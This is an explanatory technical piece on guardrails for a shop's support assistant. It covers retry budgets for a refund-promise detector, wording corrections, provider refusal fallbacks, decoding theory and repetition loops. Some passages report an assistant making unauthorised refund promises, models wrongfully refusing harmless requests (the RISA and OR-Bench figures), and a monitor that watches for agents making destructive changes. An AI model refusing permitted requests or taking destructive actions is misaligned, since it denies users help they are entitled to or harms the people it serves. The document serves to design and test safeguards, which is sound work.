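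This evidence applies less directly to a filtered system, because the models in Mirzaei's experiment had to find their own mistakes, while the shop's assistant would receive the detector's verdict. His sampling baseline also took the most common answer, and support replies can't be counted that way. However, Reflexion, a method in which the model decides whether to retry, never retried on the smallest model because the model judged all its answers correct. The same could happen if the shop used the assistant to judge its own replies.

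In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) ask a model to revise its solution with greedy decoding, and they sample a new solution if the revision is identical to the original. In tests with a 7-billion-weight mathematics model, 49% of first revisions changed nothing. Many of those solutions may have been correct, since the prompt told the model to copy a solution that needed no correction. On one benchmark, switching to new solutions raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.6%, which matched spending the whole budget on independent samples. On two harder benchmarks, independent samples alone were better by up to 7.3 points. If the shop asks again and gets the rejected reply back, it has good reason to return to the original prompt.

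Other experiments favour re-asking. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared attempts to improve flawed responses with and without outside feedback, on 2,000 synthetic cases and 1,000 natural ones. On the synthetic cases, feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. The comparison shows that the feedback contained useful information, but not that re-asking would beat sampling a new response.

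In one experiment on school mathematics problems, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) included the previous answer in each retry prompt, with a note that it was wrong. Allowed an average of two attempts per problem, a 70-billion-weight Llama model solved 78.9% of the problems, compared with 49.6% for a baseline without the notes. An 8-billion-weight model did slightly worse with the notes, at 63.6% against 66.7%. However, *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that even large models of the time, including Claude 3.7, failed to take in all of the feedback they received. The paper ruled out several explanations, such as the model's confidence, but did not find the cause.

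These results support resampling as the default for a small model and for any fault the original prompt already forbids. If the shop's instructions already include "never promise a refund", repeating that rule in an error message adds little information. Re-asking is easier to justify when the error message can add information the model didn't have, for example that the order record shows no approval. The evidence comes mostly from code and mathematics, so the shop should test both methods on its own rejected replies.

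### Naming the fault without repeating it

An error message can also make the unwanted text more likely by mentioning it. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) instructed models not to mention a concept and measured how strongly the concept returned. The rebound appeared immediately after the instruction and grew when longer text or text on a related subject followed. The correction should probably come at the end of the prompt, so that a long conversation about a late parcel, for example, doesn't follow it.

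*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) analysed about 620 cases in which a model produced a word that its instructions had forbidden. In just over a quarter of them, naming the word had raised its probability. In 40%, the instruction had lowered the probability, but not enough to prevent the word. The paper suggests forbidding a category instead of the exact word, for example by writing "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris".

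Telling a model to avoid a topic partly works, but leaving the topic out of the prompt works better. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal activations. A concept was harder to recover when the prompt told the model to suppress it than when the prompt simply mentioned it, but much easier to recover than when the concept was absent.

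The shop can't avoid mentioning a refund in its correction, because the customer has already asked for one. But it can avoid quoting the rejected promise, which the model might copy. "This order has no approved refund. Explain that the returns team will review the request" is a better correction than "Do not say that the full amount is on its way".

### Wrongful refusals need a different action

A guardrail can also correct replies that are too cautious. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, describe a system that checks whether the model has refused a request and whether it should have. Fixed rules judge the clearest requests. For the others, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations after the prompt and estimates whether the request is harmful. The system then takes one of three actions:

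- If the model answered a request that it should have refused, the system replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.
- If the model refused a harmless request, the system asks it to generate again with added safety guidance.
- If the evidence is weak or agrees with what the model did, the system keeps the reply.

The two corrections are not equally reliable. Let q be the probability that the system chooses the right action after an error, and let ρ be the probability that a regenerated reply really answers the request. Then:

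chance of correcting a wrongful answer = q

chance of correcting a wrongful refusal = q × ρ

q can differ between the two kinds of error. A fixed refusal always refuses, so the only possible mistake is choosing to refuse when another action was needed. Regeneration relies on the same model that just refused, which may refuse again.

The researchers tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. On each of three sets of harmful requests, every model correctly refused more often, by 12 to 44 percentage points. Results on harmless requests were mixed. Qwen3-4B refused 46% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound risky, down from 55%. On another such set, all three models refused more often, by 3 to 10 points.

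The OR-Bench figures give a rough estimate of ρ. The system chose regeneration for 84 of Qwen3-4B's 107 wrongful refusals. With regeneration as the only action, refusals fell from 55% to 45% of 200 prompts, a drop of about 20 refusals, so about a quarter of the regenerations replaced a refusal with an answer. The researchers used deterministic decoding and allowed one regeneration, so random sampling or further attempts might succeed more often.

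The shop faces the same asymmetry. A fixed message reliably stops an unauthorised promise, but it can't give a customer with an approved refund the amount and date they need. Chang and colleagues' classifier, like Li and Zhan's, does not suit a rented model.

### When the provider stops the reply

Some providers run their own classifiers, which can stop a reply before it reaches the shop's detector. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what a client program should do when this happens with recent Claude models. The API returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. The client should discard any partial text and send the request to a different Claude model, because resampling from the same model usually produces another refusal. For the rest of the conversation, the client should stay with the model that answered.

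Anthropic can also make the switch on its own servers, using either a model it recommends or up to three that the developer names. If the response is being streamed, the second model continues from the partial text; otherwise it starts over without seeing that text. If the second model is overloaded, the client receives the original refusal, so the developer has to plan enough capacity for both models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's own apps switch automatically, but API customers have to turn the feature on.

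If a client continues the conversation without switching, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* instructs developers to first remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the whole history, because the refusals will otherwise continue. For a support assistant, removing the one turn is better, since clearing everything would also erase the order number and the complaint.

Changing the model is not always the right response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* advises developers to change the prompt, rather than the model, when the prompt asks a model to reproduce its internal reasoning. If a reply stops because it has reached the length limit, the developer should raise the limit or ask the model to continue.

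Switching models can cost more than the second generation alone. When a classifier stops a reply midway, Anthropic charges for the input and the text generated so far, and then for the request to the second model. Providers cache processed prompts to make later turns cheaper, but each model has its own cache, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, so the second model has to process the conversation from the beginning. The credit refunds the extra cost of this reprocessing for most models.

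OpenAI warns that rewording a request does not change whether OpenAI's rules allow it. The company asks users to contact support if a clearly harmless request keeps getting blocked. For some requests that undergo additional checks, OpenAI offers a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model.

The rules are stricter for agents, which act as well as write. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes a monitor that looks for signs, such as destructive changes, that an agent running on an Astra model has misread its instructions. If the monitor ends a conversation in the API, the client can't resume it. OpenAI suggests that developers give someone a way to review what the agent did, since it may already have moved data or deleted files.

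## How many retries to allow, and what still gets through

Raising the retry loop's budget, k, sends fewer customers to the fallback, but each extra attempt is another chance for the detector to miss a refund promise. Both effects can be calculated from p, s and f, provided that these values hold for the individual prompt and not just on average over all prompts.

### The arithmetic for one prompt

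A reply can pass the detector in two ways: it can be good and escape a false alarm, or it can be bad and go unnoticed. Adding the two chances gives the acceptance probability:

a = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − s)

With the shop's figures of p = 5%, s = 90% and f = 2%, this is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.931 + 0.005 = 0.936.

If the system resamples from the same prompt, each attempt is independent and passes with the same probability a. The chance that attempt j is the first to pass is then (1 − a)^(j − 1) × a. Summing over the attempts gives the other quantities.

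| Quantity | Formula | Shop, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attempts without a limit | 1 / a | 1.07 |
| Mean attempts with at most k | (1 − (1 − a)^k) / a | 1.07 |
| Share of requests that end in the fallback | (1 − a)^k | 0.026% |
| Bad share among delivered replies | p(1 − s) / a | 0.53% |
| Bad deliveries as a share of all requests | (1 − (1 − a)^k) × p(1 − s) / a | 0.53% |

The share of delivered replies that are bad does not depend on k. A reply that passes on the third attempt is as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first, because every attempt has the same chance of producing a bad reply and the same chance of the filter missing it. Out of 10,000 requests a day, about 53 customers would receive an unauthorised promise, instead of 500 without the filter, and about three would get the fallback. On these figures, there is little reason not to retry.

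*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formulas for mean attempts and accuracy, but only for a fixed query. The formulas count generations, not tokens, so they greatly underestimate the compute used when a reply loops until it hits the length limit. They also apply only to random resampling, because re-asking changes p from one attempt to the next.

### Why the average misleads

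Suppose 5% of the shop's prompts are hard ones from furious customers with late parcels, and the assistant promises a refund on 95% of these. On the remaining, easy prompts, it does so only 0.26% of the time. The overall base rate is still 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 0.26% = 5%, and the detector is the same.

On a hard prompt, a = 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.049 + 0.095 = 0.144. Of the replies that pass, 0.095 / 0.144 = 66% are bad. The detector still catches nine promises in ten, but good replies are so rare that the missed promises outnumber them. On an easy prompt, a = 0.978 and only about 0.03% of accepted replies are bad.

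Suppose 500 of 10,000 requests are hard. If the system allows only one attempt, the hard prompts produce 500 × 0.095 = 47.5 bad deliveries and the easy ones 2.5, for a total of 50, or 0.5% of requests. If it allows three, a hard prompt reaches the second attempt with probability 0.856 and the third with probability 0.856² = 0.733. That makes 1 + 0.856 + 0.733 = 2.589 attempts on average, each with a 0.095 chance of delivering a promise. The hard prompts then produce 500 × 2.589 × 0.095 = 123 bad deliveries and the easy ones 2.6, for a total of about 126, or 1.26% of requests. A hard prompt fails all three attempts with probability 0.856³ = 0.627, so 314 hard requests, or 3.1% of all requests, end in the fallback, and the easy prompts add almost none.

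The table compares this case with the one in which every prompt has the same base rate.

| Attempts allowed | Bad deliveries, all prompts at 5% | Fallbacks, all prompts at 5% | Bad deliveries, hard and easy prompts | Fallbacks, hard and easy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 640 | 50 | 640 |
| 2 | 53 | 41 | 91 | 371 |
| 3 | 53 | 3 | 126 | 314 |
| 5 | 53 | 0 | 181 | 230 |
| No limit | 53 | 0 | 332 | 0 |

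The first row is identical in both cases, so a developer who tests the filter with a single attempt per request can't tell them apart. The difference appears with the second attempt, because the filter rejects replies to hard prompts more often. Hard prompts make up 5% of first attempts, but 67% of second attempts and 99% of third attempts. Of the 371 requests that reach a third attempt, more receive a refund promise (about 35) than a good reply (about 23).

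The detector's own errors can cluster too. If it catches only 70% of promises on hard prompts, perhaps because angry customers lead the model to use unusual wording, then with three attempts about 300 promises reach those customers instead of 123. Suppose also that all the false alarms fall on the 4% of requests from customers with approved refunds, and that the detector flags half of the good replies to them. The overall false-positive rate is still 2%, but one in eight of those customers, or 50 people a day, has three good replies flagged in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would happen to fewer than one person a day.

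Some systems avoid the fallback by delivering the rejected reply with the lowest score. This is a bad idea on a hard prompt, where 99.9% of rejected replies contain a real promise (0.855 of the 0.856 rejection probability).

### The 2024 warning about imperfect checks

By 2024, sampling answers until one passed a check had raised hopes that weak models could match strong ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted a program if it passed the tests supplied with HumanEval, a standard benchmark, and counted it as correct if it also passed the much more thorough hidden tests of HumanEval+. They used at least 200 programs per task from each model on this benchmark.

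With unlimited retries, accuracy can rise only to the share of accepted programs that are correct, which is 1 − p(1 − s)/a in the notation above. If a stronger model's first-try accuracy is higher than that, the weaker model cannot match it with any number of retries. Several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason. Weaker models also wrote more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones, so retries gave the least reliable results for the models that needed them most.

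The researchers then gave 1 point for a correct program, deducted between 0 and 8 points for an accepted but faulty one, and gave nothing for a task with no accepted program. They deducted nothing for computation. When the penalty for a faulty program was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison.

The paper explains the result with a version of the hard-and-easy split. For Llama 3.1 8B, it puts 58% of tasks in an easy group, where the model was right 87% of the time, and 42% in a hard group, where the model was right 13% of the time. The tests caught 75% of faulty programs and never rejected a correct one. One rejection therefore raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. On a hard task, the next attempt has a 13% chance of delivering a correct program and a 22% chance of delivering a faulty one (0.87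 × 0.25).

The models in the study are now old, and a current model would solve most of these tasks on the first attempt. Misses rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not identify why. But the arithmetic also applies to newer models and to tasks other than programming, wherever prompts differ in difficulty and the check sometimes misses bad outputs.

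### A stricter threshold instead of more attempts

Retries also let developers use a stricter detector. Suppose a lower rejection threshold raises the shop's sensitivity from 90% to 98% and its false-positive rate from 2% to 10%. With three attempts and the same mix of hard and easy prompts, the number of bad replies delivered falls from 126 to 27. Fallbacks rise from 314 to 420, and the number of customers who receive a good reply hardly changes, from 9,561 to 9,553. That number holds steady because when the detector wrongly rejects a reply to an easy prompt, a second attempt nearly always passes. Bad replies fall because the stricter detector catches many of the promises it previously missed on hard prompts.

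Dorner and colleagues analyse this trade-off in general using the detector's ROC curve, which plots the share of good answers it accepts against the share of bad answers it accepts as the threshold changes. If the curve is concave, meaning that loosening the threshold admits fewer extra good answers for each extra bad one, a stricter threshold never lowers accuracy. The highest accuracy the system can reach depends on how steep the curve is at the strictest thresholds. If those thresholds still let bad answers through, accuracy levels off below 100% however many attempts the system makes.

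They also prove that results at lenient thresholds can't predict results at strict ones, because the two depend on opposite ends of the curve. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a 4-billion-weight judge and a 32-billion-weight judge performed equally well when the system drew few answers per question, but differently when it drew more. The shop should therefore measure s and f at the threshold it plans to use.

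The same work compares retrying with best-of-N, which draws a fixed number of answers and delivers the one with the best score. If the curve is concave and both methods average the same number of draws, retrying until an answer passes is at least as accurate as best-of-N, and the two methods converge as the number of draws grows. Best-of-N can run its draws at the same time, so the customer waits for only one generation. Its disadvantage for the shop is that it always delivers a reply, even when all N replies promise a refund.

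### The distribution that a perfect filter produces

A perfect detector with unlimited retries removes the bad replies and scales up the good ones by a common factor, as the first section explained. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives a measure of how far this moves the output from the original model. For a new distribution Q and an original distribution P, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) × ln(Q(y) / P(y))

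The divergence between Q and P is zero when the two are identical. After filtering, Q(y) / P(y) equals 1/a for every reply that Q can produce, so the divergence is −ln a. With a perfect detector, a prompt with p = 5% has a = 0.95 and a divergence of 0.05, while a hard prompt with p = 95% has a = 0.05 and a divergence of 3.0.

No other distribution that avoids all bad replies stays closer to the original model. For any such distribution R, with Q still the filtered one,

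KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q) − ln a

and the first term on the right is zero only if R is the filtered distribution itself. The cost of reaching it by resampling grows exponentially with the divergence, because the mean number of attempts, 1/a, equals e raised to the power −ln a. For the hard prompt that is 20 attempts, even with a perfect detector.

Training can aim at the same distribution. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards good answers and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

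J(Q) = average reward under Q − β × KL(Q‖P)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible Q under this objective is

Q*(y) = P(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The original model plays the part of a prior belief, and the reward acts as evidence that updates it. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates, rewrites the objective as J(Q) = β ln Z − β × KL(Q‖Q*). The first term is a constant, so raising J means bringing Q closer to Q*.

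If every good reply gets a reward of 1 and every refund promise gets 0, the ideal trained model would make promises in 1.9% of replies at β = 1 and 0.035% at β = 0.2 for a prompt with p = 5%. For a hard prompt, it would still make promises in 11% of replies at β = 0.2. The relative probabilities of the good replies don't change. As β approaches zero, the promises disappear and Q* approaches the filtered distribution. Dorner and colleagues prove this limit for any accept-or-reject detector.

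Removing the penalty altogether is different from making it very small, because without it any model that always earns the top reward satisfies the objective, including one that sends every customer the same apology. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite cases in translation, summarisation and dialogue where training for reward alone made text less fluent, less varied or more repetitive.

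Filtering and fine-tuning can be seen as two ways of approximating the same target. With either method, a developer can choose the wrong target or fail to reach the right one. Failing to reach it is a greater risk with fine-tuning, because there may be no setting of the weights that matches the target exactly.

The first mistake affects both methods if they rely on the same detector. In the hard-and-easy example, training on the detector's verdicts would ideally produce the result in the "no limit" row of the table, 332 promises per 10,000 requests. That is a modest improvement on 500 but much worse than blocking after one attempt. Human labels on the hard prompts would give training a better target.

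### Checking as the text grows

Resampling whole replies becomes impractical when acceptable outputs are rare. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a toy model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, with c forbidden. The chance that a text of H letters contains no c is (2/3)^H, so an acceptable 20-letter text takes about 3,300 attempts on average. Checking each letter as it arrives and redrawing any c takes an average of 1.5 draws per letter, or 30 in all.

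For ordinary text, a step-by-step check needs a value function, which estimates how likely an unfinished text is to end acceptably. StreamGuard similarly forecasts how unsafe a reply will become. With exact values, checking each step produces the same distribution as filtering whole outputs. Learned values contain errors, which can accumulate. In the toy case, if the value function slightly overrates texts ending in "a", the final distribution's distance from the target grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the text's length.

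Rohatgi and colleagues correct the drift by backtracking at random. Their algorithm, VGB, treats writing as a walk on a tree, where each move either adds a token or removes the last one. The weight for removing a token is the estimated value of the current text. The weight for adding a token is its probability under the model multiplied by the estimated value of the longer text. Suppose the beginning "Good news!" has an estimated value of 0.6, but its possible continuations have an average value of 0.2. From that beginning, the walk removes a token three times out of four, so the overrated beginning loses its advantage.

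If the estimates are within a constant factor of the truth and the final check is exact, VGB comes as close to the target distribution as the developer likes. The number of steps it needs grows polynomially with the length of the text, while resampling whole outputs can take exponentially many. The guarantee does not cover a final check that misses promises. Even with perfect values, VGB removes a token about as often as it adds one. In tests on bracket sequences and on writing test cases for a Python function, it matched the target better than simple step-by-step checking on several measures, but usually used more computation.

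Without such a correction, search guided by an imperfect check can do worse than unguided sampling. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that, with two 7-billion-weight models, guided search did better than unguided sampling when samples were few and worse when they were many. It attributes the reversal to checks that misranked solution paths or wrongly discarded them.

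Graded scores can also require many retries. They let a developer make low-risk replies more likely without banning every reply above a risk threshold. Standard rejection sampling does this by accepting each proposal with probability exp(v − B), where v is the proposal's estimated value and B is an upper limit on all values. If most values are far below B, the system rejects almost every proposal. The only general bound on the number of proposals is e^(2B) per step, which is about 7 for B = 1 and 55 for B = 2. Halving the penalty for moving away from the model doubles B.

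*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with a learned one that depends on the text so far. When that text cannot lead to a high score, the method accepts a mediocre continuation sooner. This introduces a small error in the distribution, which the developer controls with one setting. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the method needed 12.5 times fewer proposals than ordinary rejection sampling. On LLaDA, a diffusion language model, it needed 20% to 40% fewer than best-of-N for comparable results on a fixed prompt.

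The shop has little use for either method at present. Its filter makes a yes-or-no decision and passes 94% of replies, so resampling requires 7% more generations on average in the simple case. On the hard prompts, its main problem is promises the filter misses, which a faster sampler would not catch. Even formal guarantees depend on the check. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, prove that their decoding method yields safe text with probability approaching one, but "safe" means safe according to a given cost function. In their experiments, the practical version reached safety rates of 91% with one 7-billion-weight model and 100% with another.

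### A rule for setting k

The right budget depends on what the fallback costs compared with a bad delivery. Let F be the cost of sending one request to the fallback, L the loss from one delivered bad reply and c the cost of one more attempt. For requests that have already failed j − 1 times, let A be the chance that attempt j passes and B the chance that it passes and is bad. The attempt is worth making if

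A × F − B × L > c

The first term is the benefit of avoiding the fallback, and the second is the expected harm. If attempts use few resources, the rule simplifies to allowing attempt j as long as B / A, the bad share of replies accepted at that attempt, is below F / L.

In the earlier shop example, a transfer to a human costs $3, a missed promise $30 and a retry 10 cents, so the limit, F / L, is 10%. If every prompt had the same 5% base rate, the bad share would be 0.53% at every attempt and retrying would always save money. With hard and easy prompts, the bad share is 0.53% at the first attempt, 15% at the second and 61% at the third. The shop should make one attempt and transfer the rest, because the second attempt is already over the limit. One attempt costs it about $3,420 a day, two cost $3,900 and three cost $4,810. If a transfer cost $6, the limit would be 20% and two attempts would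 be best.

Using the same k for every request ignores the difference between hard and easy prompts, though. In the example, 95% of the promises that the detector catches on the first attempt come from hard prompts, and almost all the false alarms come from easy ones. A second, slower judge that reads only the rejected replies could separate the two groups. The system would then retry after a false alarm and go straight to the fallback after a confirmed promise. If the shop can recognise hard prompts before generating anything, it can send all 500 to a human and allow two attempts on the rest, for about $1,600 a day. That figure assumes perfect recognition, so a real classifier would do worse.

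Without any data, two attempts are a reasonable start for faults that do little harm, and one attempt for faults that do much more harm than the fallback. Once there are logs, the quickest way to check whether to change the number is to compare the rejection rate at each attempt, which needs no labels. If prompts are alike, the rate stays at 6.4%. In the hard-and-easy case it rises to 58% at the second attempt and 85% at the third, a clear sign that further retries are going to the wrong prompts.

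To apply the rule, the developer needs human labels on accepted replies, grouped by attempt number. About 270 of the shop's replies pass on the second attempt each day. If 15% of these are bad, labelling 200 of them would estimate that share to within about five percentage points. A random sample of all accepted replies would contain too few from later attempts to show how many of those are bad.

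For each attempt, the log should therefore hold:

- an identifier that links all attempts at the same request, and the attempt number
- the full prompt, the reply and the type of request, such as a late parcel or an approved refund
- the detector's score, the threshold and the verdict
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the detector, and the sampling settings
- the number of tokens, the time taken and the reason the generation stopped
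- the final outcome: a delivered reply or a fallback, and any later complaint or disputed refund

Customers' messages contain personal data, so the shop also has to decide who may read these records and when to delete them. Near-identical replies with the same request identifier are worth counting separately, because they suggest that the sampling settings produce too little variety for a retry to help.

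## Repetition loops and degenerate text

Near-identical attempts can also be a sign of looping, a fault that retries handle badly. A looping model repeats the same sentence, record or reasoning step until it reaches its token limit. Suppose the shop's assistant reasons about an order before it replies, and keeps repeating that the parcel was late, so the late-delivery rule applies. It never promises a refund, so the refund detector doesn't flag the output, but the customer waits and gets no reply.

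### How a loop starts and grows

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* drew wide attention to loops in 2019, and *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured how the probability of a sentence rises with each repetition. In the October preprint *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) extended this measurement to 200 repetitions on eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They filled the context with copies of a sentence and recorded the probability of each token of the next copy. After 200 copies, the typical odds in favour of continuing the loop ranged from about 400 to 1 for Llama-3.2-3B to about 66 million to 1 for Gemma-2-9B.

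In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) link this growth to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In the 14-billion-weight model they examined, attention fell mainly on the very start of the text and on the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are all repetition, the prediction depends mostly on the repeated text.

That explains why a loop continues, but not why it starts. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) attribute the start to errors in learning. At many points in its reasoning, the model can take either a useful step that is hard to find or an easy step that leads back to where it was. For the shop's assistant, the hard step might be working out which of five policy clauses covers the order, and the easy step might be restating the complaint.

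Suppose the training examples take the easy step with probability p and the correct hard step otherwise, but the model can't tell the correct hard step from n − 1 others. The best it can do in training is to spread the remaining probability evenly:

P(easy step) = p

P(each hard step) = (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step gets 30% of the probability and each hard step gets 14%. Greedy decoding therefore always takes the easy step, although the training examples took it less than a third of the time.

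The researchers tested this on a small model with about 85 million weights, trained on walks through simple maps. Each map had a start, a junction and five branches, one of which led to the goal. At each point, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the trained model kept going back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, while a random choice of branch would have succeeded in 20%. With shorter branches, the correct choice was easier to learn, and the loops disappeared.

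Small errors can also cause loops if they persist. In another version of the task, the training walks chose among the five branches at random and started again after a wrong choice. The model learned probabilities close to the correct 20% each, but it favoured the same branches on each return. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding therefore kept trying the same wrong branches and solved 44% of the maps, while sampling at a temperature above zero solved about 99%.

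Both patterns appear in the reasoning of OpenThinker3-1.5B, an open model. On one contest problem, it kept restating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. On another, it made an arithmetic mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. The map experiments show these mechanisms can produce loops, but they don't show how many of the loops in large models come from each.

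### Which models loop, and on which problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as a loop if the same 30-token string appeared at least 20 times. The table gives the share of looping responses at temperature 0 for two groups of models.

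| Models | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, with its teacher QwQ-32B in the last column | 30% | 10% | 4% |

Larger models looped less in both groups. The second row also compares students with their teacher, since OpenThinker3 was trained to imitate QwQ-32B's reasoning. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as rarely as the teacher. The gap between 30% and 4% is therefore the study's best evidence that loops come from imperfect learning.

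Most models also looped more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hard problems and 13% at the easy ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on problems they could solve, because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated lines announcing it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

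Loops became much rarer as the temperature rose, but the students still wrote longer responses than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. Random sampling gets the model out of a loop without making it more likely to choose the useful step. In a version of the hard map task where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model at temperature 1 took an average of 67 steps, while a perfect learner would have taken 25. In the version with only small errors, both averages were about 30. Raising the temperature may therefore be enough when the model's errors are small, but it works poorly when the model has not learned the task.

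Duan and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation between a model's size and how often it looped. They wrote 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as square roots to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes, and told models to show every step. Their figures suggest they found no correlation because they counted two kinds of loop: repeated digits and repeated statements.

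| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Within each Qwen group, repeated statements became rarer as the models grew, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues. Repeated digits did not become rarer, and they make up most of the Qwen3 totals. Training clearly affects repetition too, since Qwen3-8B repeated statements far less often than a distilled model four times its size.

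The Claude and Gemini models did not loop on the study's other two sets of problems, so their rates of about 5% apply to tasks designed to cause loops. Both models date from 2025. In Chen and Wang's tests, a newer open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, looped in 4.5% of its outputs, compared with 15.6% for Qwen3-4B on the same prompts. A company using a more recent commercial model should count loops in its own logs instead of assuming any of these rates.

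### When the decoder removes the exit

A model in a loop nearly always gives some probability to other tokens. Chen and Wang show that the decoder can reduce the chance of choosing them to exactly zero. The context is fixed while the loop continues, so the chance of staying in the loop is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose the shop's assistant is repeating a 20-token sentence and gives each token a probability of 0.99. Under plain sampling, the chance of another complete copy is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and the chance of ten more copies is 13%. The loop would probably end by itself within a few hundred tokens.

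With top-p set to 0.9, the loop token reaches the threshold by itself, so the decoder drops every alternative and raises the loop token's probability to 1. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. For any top-p threshold above 0.5, a position locks exactly when the loop token's probability reaches the threshold. If all 20 positions lock and stay locked, the assistant will repeat the sentence until it reaches the token limit.

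A model can leave a loop if the loop token's probability is below the top-p threshold at even one position. With a threshold of 0.9, if the loop token has a probability of 0.85 and the next candidate has 0.10, top-p sampling keeps both. After rescaling, the model has about a 10.5% chance of leaving the loop each time it reaches that position. But the loop token's probability rises with repetition, so this chance may soon disappear. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 copies for half of the test sentences to reach a probability of at least 0.9 at every position.

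A low temperature can reduce the probability needed to lock a position. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, a probability of about 0.82 is enough at the 0.9 threshold. Some software applies top-p first, including llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, in its default settings. Raising the temperature then has no effect on a locked position, because only one token is left to choose from. A developer who plans to retry at a higher temperature should check this order first.

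Turning off top-p makes it possible for the model to escape a locked loop, but if the chance of escape is very small, the model is unlikely to escape before it reaches the token limit. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for structured output such as tables, logs and JSON, and collected 360 outputs from each. With the recommended settings, 59 of Qwen's outputs and 54 of Llama's looped until they reached the limit. At temperature 0.6 without top-p, 53 and 40 did. At temperature 1 without top-p, 24 and 0 did, but Llama produced only 47% of the items the prompts asked for, down from 66%.

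### Penalties that stop growing

Many decoders can also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the raw scores of tokens that have already appeared. If no other candidate is penalized, subtracting a penalty d from the loop token's score divides its odds by e^d. In the example, the loop token's probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The position stays locked while the odds are at least 9 to 1, which corresponds to the top-p threshold of 0.9.

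- A penalty of 1 reduces the odds to 36 to 1, so the position stays locked.
- A penalty of 2 reduces them to 13 to 1, so it still stays locked.
- A penalty of 3 reduces them to about 5 to 1, and an exit opens.

But if further repetition has raised the odds to 400 to 1, a penalty of 3 leaves them at 20 to 1, so the position is locked again. A penalty with an upper limit therefore raises the probability at which locking begins but can't prevent it. A penalty that keeps growing will eventually unlock any position, as long as tokens that haven't yet appeared keep some minimum probability.

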